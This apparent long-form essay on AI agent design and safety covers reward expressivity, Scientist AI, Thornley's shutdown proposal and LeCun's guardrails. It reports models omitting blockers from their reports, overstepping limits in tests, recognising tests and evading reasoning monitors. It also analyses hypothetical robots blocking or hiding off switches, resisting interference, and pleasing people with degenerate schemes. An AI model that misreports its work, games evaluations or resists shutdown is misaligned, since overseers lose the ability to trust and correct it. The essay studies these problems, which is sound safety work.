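Users depend on an agent to tell them when something blocks its work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

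A grader that gave smooth reports higher scores could produce this habit, as in the example of the missing file, but the finding doesn't establish the cause. The improvement in Codex shows that wording can counteract a habit without further training. The omissions may therefore depend on which product someone uses.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when it faces a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, overstepped in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, GPT-6 Astra also mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being tested, which casts doubt on whether it would do as well outside tests. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that the evaluation company Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour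 in its own tests of the model but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing about evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An agent that behaves well only when it expects to be graded would pass every test it recognized, so its test results would be poor evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

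In a second post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is a commentator's opinion, and the post also quotes a result that suggests otherwise. The model scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark of professional work, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

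### Scientist AI

Some researchers would remove reward from training too. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available observations and estimates how probable each theory is. The other uses the theories to answer questions, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

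$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory})$$

Suppose someone asks how likely the cup robot is to break the glass by lifting it off the shelf. The system gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the glass is loose and 0.1 to the theory that it is stuck. Lifting breaks a loose glass 1% of the time and a stuck one 50% of the time, so the answer is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 6%. A system that used only the most probable theory would answer 1%.

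Training would still minimize an error, since the theories have to fit the data. But it wouldn't reward the system for the effects of its answers, so it would give the system no direct incentive to influence people.

The design excludes action, which is most of what people want from an agent. People could use it for research and act on the answers themselves. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. If the robot's user set the threshold at 2%, the guardrail would block the attempt to lift the glass.

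But the other agent may have learned from rewards, and its search for plans might still find some whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as planners find the errors in a world model. The threshold also needs to account for risk that accumulates over many actions. If each check covered a single action and allowed a 1% chance of harm, 100 independent actions could together carry a 63% chance.

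Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Whether the system has goals therefore depends on how people use it as well as how they train it. The largest untested assumptions are that a network as capable as today's leading models can give trustworthy probabilities for rare harms, and that it won't acquire goals in training anyway.

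### Predicting approval in hindsight

Another proposal replaces the agent's reward with a prediction. A network learns to predict text and then, from examples of correct answers, to answer questions. At each step of a task, the software gives the network the latest observation and the user's written goals, and asks which action people will consider best in hindsight. The agent then takes the action the network predicts.

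Hindsight matters because people often approve of a plan before they know what it will do. A user might approve "clear the shelf" in advance, but not after seeing that a glass was broken. An agent with a network that predicted the later judgment would move the glass to the table.

The proposal relies on the network giving the most likely answer instead of choosing an answer that makes itself come true. One suggested test is to ask the network whether the next card a person lays on the table will be a heart. If it answers "yes", the person lays the queen of hearts, and if it answers "no", a random card from the pack. "Yes" is therefore always correct, while "no" is correct three quarters of the time. A network that chooses its answers to make them correct should answer "yes", so a "no" is some evidence that it isn't doing this. A "yes" is harder to interpret, because a network that only predicts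 would also answer "yes" if it predicted that it would answer "yes".

The same circularity affects real decisions. If an action would mislead people into approving of it, "they will approve" is a correct prediction. The simulated robot won approval this way when it put its hand between the object and the camera. Supporters of the proposal suggest adding training examples in which the right answer is the honest action. They also suggest having earlier versions of the network and a human reviewer vet new examples. Nobody knows whether a limited set of examples would teach a general rule.

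The proposal would give up some strengths of reinforcement learning. An agent that learns by trial and error can discover methods that no person would have thought of or recognized as good. A predictor of approval can learn from reality only if its training includes questions answered by events instead of opinions. It would also have to keep learning while it works and focus that learning on the question at hand, which the proposal treats as two unsolved problems.

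A developer might try to recover the lost performance by generating thousands of possible actions and choosing the one with the highest predicted approval. That would make predicted approval the planning objective and bring back the problem of adversarial plans.

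## Can a goal always be rewritten as a reward?

It may be possible to translate a goal given as a photograph, a planning condition or a target range into a reward function. If every goal could be translated this way, leaving out the reward would only change how people write goals down. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that every goal can be. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for such a translation to exist.

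### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, such as a 90% chance of a run where the robot shelves the cup and a 10% chance of a run where it drops the cup. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the preferred prospect always has the higher expected utility.

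The numbers come from comparing gambles. Suppose the best outcome is the cup on the intended shelf, with a utility of 1, and the worst is the cup in pieces, with a utility of 0. If the user would be equally happy with either the cup on the lower shelf or a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the lower shelf has a utility of 0.8.

This gives a utility to each whole history. A designer could turn it into a reward by making each step's reward the change in the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward could require the whole history, while a Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

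| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A goal that doesn't rank a short run against a long one |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring shelf to table, table to sink and sink to shelf |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Shelve as many cups as possible with an average breakage risk of at most 1% |
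| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any extra risk to a person, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Shelve the cup only after washing it, when the state doesn't show whether it is clean |

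In the independence example, a fast plan shelves ten cups with a 2% risk of breaking the glass, and a slow plan shelves four with no risk. The fast plan exceeds the risk limit, so the slow one is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or does nothing. The fast plan then shelves five cups on average at an acceptable 1% risk, and the slow plan shelves only two. The fast plan is now better, although both plans were mixed with the same third option.

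The fifth axiom gives utility the form of a discounted sum. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, but it is always a number from 0 to 1, so multiplying a difference by it can't reverse a ranking. In the washing example, adding a washing step first does reverse the ranking, because shelving the cup is worse than leaving it on the table if the cup is dirty but better if it is clean. The designer can fix this by recording in the state whether the cup is clean, so that shelving a clean cup and shelving a dirty one are different steps and can have different rewards.

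### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a robot alternates forever between a left shelf and a right shelf, and at each visit puts one cup on the shelf, either upright or upside down. The user doesn't mind which, as long as all the cups match. The state records only which shelf the robot is at.

Let $L_x$ be the reward for placing a cup in position $x$ on the left shelf, and $R_y$ the reward for position $y$ on the right. The robot starts at the left shelf, so the value of always using $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right is:

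$$V_{xy} = L_x(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) + R_y(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{L_x + \gamma R_y}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Write $u$ for upright and $d$ for upside down. The two matching policies are $uu$ and $dd$, and the two mismatched ones are $ud$ and $du$. If the reward makes each matching policy better than each mismatched one, then $V_{uu} > V_{ud}$ and $V_{dd} > V_{du}$. Adding these gives:

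$$V_{uu} + V_{dd} > V_{ud} + V_{du}$$

But each side contains every reward exactly once, so both sides equal

$$\frac{L_u + L_d + \gamma R_u + \gamma R_d}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

and neither can be larger. No Markov reward on these states can express the goal.

A reward for upright cups would still make the robot produce matching shelves, but it can't express that upside-down cups would be just as good. The designer could solve this by including the previous cup's position in the state and rewarding each cup that matches the one before it.

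*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this example in which the two actions must differ. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid has a similar problem. The paper considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

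They also provide efficient algorithms for finding a suitable reward for a task, or establishing that none exists, when the environment is finite and fully known. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Suitable rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

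### Several objectives, risk and possibility

How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task with a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. By this standard, three kinds of task usually cannot be expressed by a Markov reward.

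A single reward can replace several rewards only if the user's ranking of policies matches the ranking by some weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore can't replace them if the user gives one reward strict priority over another, judges a policy by its lowest reward, or counts how many rewards reach a threshold.

**Risk.** Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious user may prefer the first. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. The sure 5 has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce this kind of utility across all possible trajectories. A cautious agent's willingness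 to gamble may depend on how much it has already earned, which the state doesn't include. Adding the running total to the state would again solve the problem.

The instruction "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalize them. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, because the list depends on how each environment works. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power similarly depends on which goals people could achieve, and their agent has to calculate it from a world model.

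The standard matters most for strict priorities. In a finite environment, putting a large enough weight on the first reward gives the same best policy as strict priority, but may rank other policies differently. The designer would need to know the environment well to choose that weight.

Dropping the continuity axiom makes strict priorities possible without such a weight. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority. If there is one infinitely bad outcome and preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous, the list needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and, to break ties, the expected reward. In practice, almost every action carries some risk, so a one-in-a-billion difference in the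 probability of staying safe could determine the choice, regardless of expected reward.

No other way of stating objectives is clearly best either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 methods. Reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The most expressive methods can state almost anything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimize in general.

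### Which of the designs use rewards in another form?

These results divide the designs in a way that their names don't suggest:

| Goal | Can a Markov reward express it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Match a photograph at the end of the plan | Yes | Subtract the latent distance at the last step |
| Make a condition true | Yes | Give 1 when the condition first becomes true |
| Obey a condition on the whole plan | Depends on the record | The state must show whether the plan has broken the condition |
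| Land in a range on every run | Depends on the record | The state must include the running total |
| Land in a range on average | No | Two unacceptable actions can have an acceptable mixture |
| Match a probability distribution | Not in general | A mixture can be better than each of its parts |
| Follow a written instruction | Unclear | The words don't determine a full set of preferences |

The robot with the photograph is therefore maximizing a reward in another form, even though nobody gave it one. The same is true of a classical planner with a simple goal. De Giacomo and colleagues' method, for example, repairs a goal by recording more of the history, adding facts such as "the robot has washed the cup".

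Recording more of a run's history doesn't help when the goal is a range for the average. Take the agent whose actions are worth 2 and 8 and whose aspiration is an average of 5. Always getting 2 is unacceptable and so is always getting 8, so the goal ranks them equally. By the independence axiom, a coin toss between them should be equally bad, but it gives the average of 5 that the user asked for. A reward that gave both actions the same value would make the coin toss optimal, but it would make always choosing 8 optimal too. You can't tell from the history of a single run whether a result of 8 is acceptable, because that depends on how likely the agent was to get 2 instead.

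Matching a distribution breaks the same axiom, as when the active inference robot prefers a plan that sometimes fails to either certain result.

A user can avoid the problem with averages by asking for a total between 4 and 6 on every run and rewarding the agent when it succeeds. But the agent would then maximize its probability of success, and might go to great lengths to raise that probability from 99.8% to 99.9%. An aspiration-based agent that needs only a 95% chance of success has no incentive to do this. Translating a goal into a reward can therefore bring back the maximizing that the aspiration-based design was meant to avoid.

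### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went beyond the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a company.

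In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and co-authors, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but argue that others involve conflicting objectives. For example, someone trying to persuade a colleague may also want to keep the colleague's trust. Silver and co-authors had argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for several objectives solve special cases. Vamplew and colleagues respond that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

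Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and speed. With a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on speed, the first two plans score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. At least one of these is always 5 or more, so the third plan, which always scores 4, never wins. But a user who needs at least 3 on both measures would choose the third plan. Tossing a coin between the first two would average 5 on both measures, but every run would score 0 on one of them.

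This is a strong objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to single rewards in general. If the state recorded both totals, a designer could give the agent a final reward equal to the lower total, and the balanced plan would earn the highest reward.

Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology has a similar weakness. They argue that animals have no single objective, partly because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. But a reward can depend on the state, and the state can include hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but uses the axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis doesn't describe.

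Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are more persuasive. Even if a suitable single reward exists, designers may not be able to write it down. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the user's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made. Vamplew and colleagues also compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up every available resource to make paperclips. They are concerned that Silver and co-authors present the pebble collector's growing abilities as an advantage without discussing the danger.

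### Does competence require a single score?

Even if users can state goals that no reward expresses, a capable agent might still have to adopt a single score. The usual argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it was willing to make each one. Suppose an agent prefers the shelf to the table, the table to the sink and the sink to the shelf, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three trades, it is back where it started and has lost three pennies.

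Incomplete preferences can also lead to bad trades. Thornley (2025) gives an example of such preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. You might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. This differs from indifference, because if pistachio and plain mint were equally good, mint with chocolate chips would be better than pistachio. You can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour one number, since pistachio's number would have to equal two different numbers.

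An agent with these preferences might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint. It has no objection to either swap, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself, which would give it a complete ranking.

Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, it could refuse any option worse than one it has already given up. After swapping the chocolate chips for pistachio, it would turn down the plain mint. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid these losses, contrary to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

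Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it makes an agent's preferences depend on what happened in the past. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. The aspiration-based agent does something similar when it carries its target from one day to the next. The money-pump argument therefore shows that a competent agent with incomplete preferences needs a memory or a plan, but not that it needs a single score.

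The theorems show only that some utility function would describe the preferences of an agent that satisfies the axioms. The agent could satisfy every axiom by following a fixed list of rules, without containing a score.

### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. He defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

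Complete preferences make it difficult to keep an agent neutral about when it shuts down, because its options must balance exactly. Suppose the cup robot is indifferent between running until noon and shelving 10 cups, and running until six and shelving 40. If it could shelve 41 cups by six, it would prefer the longer run and have a reason to protect itself, whereas if it could shelve 11 by noon, it would prefer the shorter run and have a reason to seek shutdown.

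Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The robot would prefer 40 cups by six to 39 by six, but would have no preference between any result at noon and any result at six. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the length of the run.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will switch the robot off at noon, and otherwise it will run until six. By spending time blocking the switch, it could lower that chance to 10%, but it would shelve one cup fewer:

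| Plan | Cups if it stops at noon | Cups if it stops at six | Expected cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 39 | 36 |

A robot that maximizes the expected number of cups blocks the switch. Thornley's robot compares the plans separately at each run length, finds blocking worse at both, and leaves the switch alone. This works even if its preferences between runs of the same length are badly wrong. The argument shows that the robot won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, but if blocking the switch required no sacrifice, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

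To train such an agent, developers lower its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It can then earn a high reward only by choosing lengths at random, which is what Thornley means by lacking a preference. So a reward in training can produce an agent with incomplete preferences. But in use, the agent still maximizes an expected utility, so it isn't an example of a competent agent without a single score.

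*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run and chose evenly between lengths. Thorstad objects that this neutrality can greatly reduce how much an agent collects. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long one 100. An agent that always extends its run collects 100, while one that chooses evenly averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

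Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as Thornley's theorems suggest. A person's request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences has a reason to comply. Thornley intends his proposal for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent. Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how often training fails in this way and how much harm those failures would do.

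## LeCun's guardrails, and whether the danger lies in the reward

Thornley would use rewards in training to make agents neutral about shutdown, whereas Yann LeCun would use reinforcement learning as little as possible. His agent would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then choose actions by minimizing costs that its designers built in. Some of these costs would be guardrails, which penalize dangerous situations whatever the task. LeCun argues that guardrails can make such an agent safe by design.

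### The objective-driven architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the agent's sensors |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions |
| Cost | Gives each state a number, its energy, which measures the agent's "discomfort" |
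| Actor | Searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total energy |
| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states along with their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the current task |

This agent plans much like the picture-guided robots, but it minimizes the total energy of all the predicted states. V-JEPA 2-AC minimizes only the distance to a goal picture when it plans, so its results aren't evidence about guardrails.

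The cost module has two parts, a fixed intrinsic cost and a critic. LeCun compares the terms of the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger. For a robot, this cost might be high when its battery is low or it is close to a fire, and low when it experiences something new or people nearby are happy. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

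The energy of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ terms are fixed and the $\mathrm{TC}_j$ terms are trained. The configurator sets their weights, $u_i$ and $v_j$, so that the agent can focus on different sub-goals at different times.

LeCun's agent computes its cost from predicted states instead of receiving a reward from the environment, so it can work out how a small change to a plan would affect the cost without trying the change. But the cost is still a single number, and *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that minimizing a sum of costs is mathematically equivalent to maximizing a sum of rewards.

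### How guardrails would work

In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separated the task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which nobody can change. The task cost applies to the last predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way:

$$\text{cost of a plan} = C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)$$

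If broken glass has a high guardrail cost, the cup robot can't avoid that cost by sweeping up the pieces before the end. In an agent that plans at several levels, guardrails would also apply to the sub-goals that each level sets for the one below.

LeCun wants agents to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." A language model's trained habits may not hold in a new situation, whereas LeCun's planner would check its guardrails each time it planned. He concludes in his slides that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

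The guarantee is weaker than it sounds if guardrails are terms in a sum. Suppose breaking a glass adds a penalty of 10 and each second of work adds 0.01. Reaching past the glass has a 1% chance of breaking it, for an expected penalty of 0.1. Moving the glass first would take 20 more seconds and add 0.2, so the robot reaches past it. A larger penalty for breakage would make the robot more careful, but an infinite one could rule out every plan, since each may have some chance of breaking the glass.

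The configurator is another weak point. If it sets a guardrail term's weight to zero, the term has no effect, even though the term itself is unchanged. LeCun recommends adjusting the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, partly to keep guardrails under control. But he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to choose sub-goals.

Guardrails also have no effect when the agent acts without planning. Because planning is slow, LeCun's agent would train a second network to imitate its plans, then use that network to react quickly without running the world model or the cost module. A robot that had learned to swing its arm across an empty kitchen might do the same with a child in the way. These reactions would be only as safe as training had made them, and LeCun criticizes language models for relying on training in the same way.

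### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. The company reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun remains unworried about losing control of AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him calling recent incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, "totally preventable". On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

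At the same event, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He expects AI to develop too gradually for any system to suddenly become powerful enough to dominate people. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is a more favorable view of such models than in his 2024 slides, where he described them as uncontrollable without a major redesign.

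The comparison with jets depends on engineers being able to find the important failures by testing. Testing works well for aircraft, partly because a jet engine doesn't search for gaps in its safety tests, but a planner that minimizes a cost function may do something close to searching for them.

### The case for keeping the goal in one place

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* gives a better argument for the design than LeCun's analogies do. If the world model only predicts, it contains no preferences of its own, and engineers can test it against what happens. The goal is in the cost module, so engineers can change it without retraining the rest of the agent. They can also explain every planned action by the world model's prediction that it would lead to a low-cost state.

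A person or program could therefore check the predicted states before the robot moved and reject any plan that included a disaster. This is harder with a language model agent, which does everything in one network.

The argument depends on people being able to understand the predicted states. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects this to be extraordinarily difficult, though easier than in other designs. The post warns that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn how the safety checks work and avoid them. It also predicts that checking will become more expensive as agents become more capable, based on a rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99% to 99.99% would multiply the cost by 100.

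Training could also mix the goal into the world model. LeCun's modules are all differentiable, so a training program could use the cost to adjust any of them, including the world model. The world model could then lower the predicted cost by predicting nicer futures. A robot trained like this might predict that glasses would survive whatever it did to them. Training the world model only on its prediction errors would avoid this problem, and Byrnes is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a model.

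Writing the guardrails would be harder. A designer can write a formula for excessive force on the arm, because a sensor measures it directly, but nobody can write one for "the glass is broken" in terms of the numbers in V-JEPA 2-AC's summaries. The robot would need a network trained to recognize broken glass. If engineers later retrained the encoder, the same numbers could mean something else, and the "fixed" guardrail would no longer measure what it used to. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes learning cost modules and preventing bad plans where the world model is inaccurate.

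### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes turns this problem into a more general objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. LeCun's 2022 paper has only a few phrases on what the cost might include, so Byrnes has to guess some of the details.

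He starts with the terms that resemble hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it predicts that people might refuse, it could charm them into agreeing or find a way to recharge without permission. Similarly, a robot that avoids pain has a reason to keep people from damaging it, and a curious one has a reason to keep them from limiting what it can explore. In each case, the robot would lower its expected cost by gaining more control over its situation.

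Removing these three terms wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for such an agent to learn at all. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People who are hungry or curious can still be good colleagues, but Byrnes attributes this to other motives, such as kindness and respect for norms. Someone without those motives may cooperate only while it is useful to them.

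LeCun does suggest adding social motives, such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines one way to build them:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
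2. A formula combines the ratings into one score, counting pain against the robot and the other four in its favour.
3. A network learns to predict the score for any frame.
4. Engineers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and they thank it constantly. The robot has company and interaction, the people look joyful and praise it, and nobody is in pain, so the scene could get the best possible score. With equal weights, that score is 39, while an ordinary afternoon rated 7, 6, 8 and 2 on the first four questions and 2 on pain would score 21.

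The network would also make mistakes about scenes unlike those it had learned from, and a planner searching for high scores would tend to find those mistakes. In Byrnes's example, the robot discovers that films of happy people raise its score. It then makes its own films and finds that certain strange textures raise the score even more. If people tried to stop it from making the films, the robot would have a reason to resist.

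The critic can fail in a similar way. It learns from the robot's past experience, but a robot that can invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything it has experienced. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one unusual plan, a thorough search will probably select that plan, much as picture-guided robots choose adversarial plans. LeCun's agent would have at least three learned parts whose errors its planner could exploit: the world model, the measure of human welfare and the critic.

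Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains somehow produce kindness, and he is working to find one. He objects to treating the problem as one detail among many. He argues that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, making it care about people would have to come before the rest of the work.

### How strong are the replies?

The usual reply to Byrnes is that engineers will find and fix these problems as they arise. In his slides, LeCun proposes to solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, and compares designing objectives with making laws. He expects machines as intelligent as cats and dogs before any as intelligent as people, which would give engineers time to learn. One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* interprets his arguments in earlier debates as relying on a series of safeguards that let people recover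 when an AI behaves badly.

This is a reasonable way to handle failures that people notice and survive, but the comparison with law only partly supports it. Companies often find loopholes, and legislators close them afterwards, with courts and police to enforce the new rules. That process wouldn't work on an agent that could hide a loophole or resist having it closed. LeCun's answer to malicious AI is that better AI would police it, which assumes that the better AI's own guardrails work.

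Simple guardrails could also do a lot of good. A limit on how hard an arm can push depends on a force sensor rather than a learned idea of human welfare, so the planner would have fewer errors to exploit. But such limits cover only the dangers someone has thought to measure. A force limit, for example, wouldn't stop a robot from deceiving people.

Another reply is that the configurator keeps changing the weights, so the agent doesn't maximize any fixed utility function. Commenters on the same post disagree about how much this helps. The agent still chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost under its current weights, and an hour-long plan is long enough to include disabling a switch.

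### Does instrumental convergence need a reward?

Byrnes's first step is an example of instrumental convergence, which means that very different final goals tend to require the same means. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on.

This is easy to see in a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that someone switches the robot off before it finishes. Let $C_{\text{off}}$ be the planning cost if that happens and $C_{\text{on}}$ the cost if the robot finishes:

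$$\mathbb{E}[C] = p\,C_{\text{off}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{on}}$$

Suppose the cost is the distance to a photograph of the cup on the shelf, and it will be 8 if the robot stops early and 1 if it finishes. With a 50% chance of shutdown, the expected cost is 4.5. If blocking the switch lowers that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 1.7. Blocking the switch lowers the expected cost whenever finishing has a lower cost than stopping early, which is true of almost any task worth giving to a robot.

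This calculation doesn't require a reward. The cost could just as well be 1 if a condition remains false and 0 if it becomes true. The conclusion depends on four things: the objective favours outcomes that the robot can bring about only if it keeps running, the world model represents the switch, the plan extends far enough to include it, and the objective doesn't penalise blocking it. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't have this problem because it plans one small movement at a time.

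In his slides, LeCun rejects the idea that robots will take over. He calls it a mistaken projection of human nature, since intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He may well be right about that desire, but the argument that robots could be dangerous doesn't depend on it, because the robot in the calculation has only one goal, which involves a cup.

A guardrail against blocking the switch would help if its penalty were large enough. But the robot could still hide the switch, lock the kitchen door or persuade its owner to leave the house, so the guardrail would have to cover every way of avoiding shutdown.

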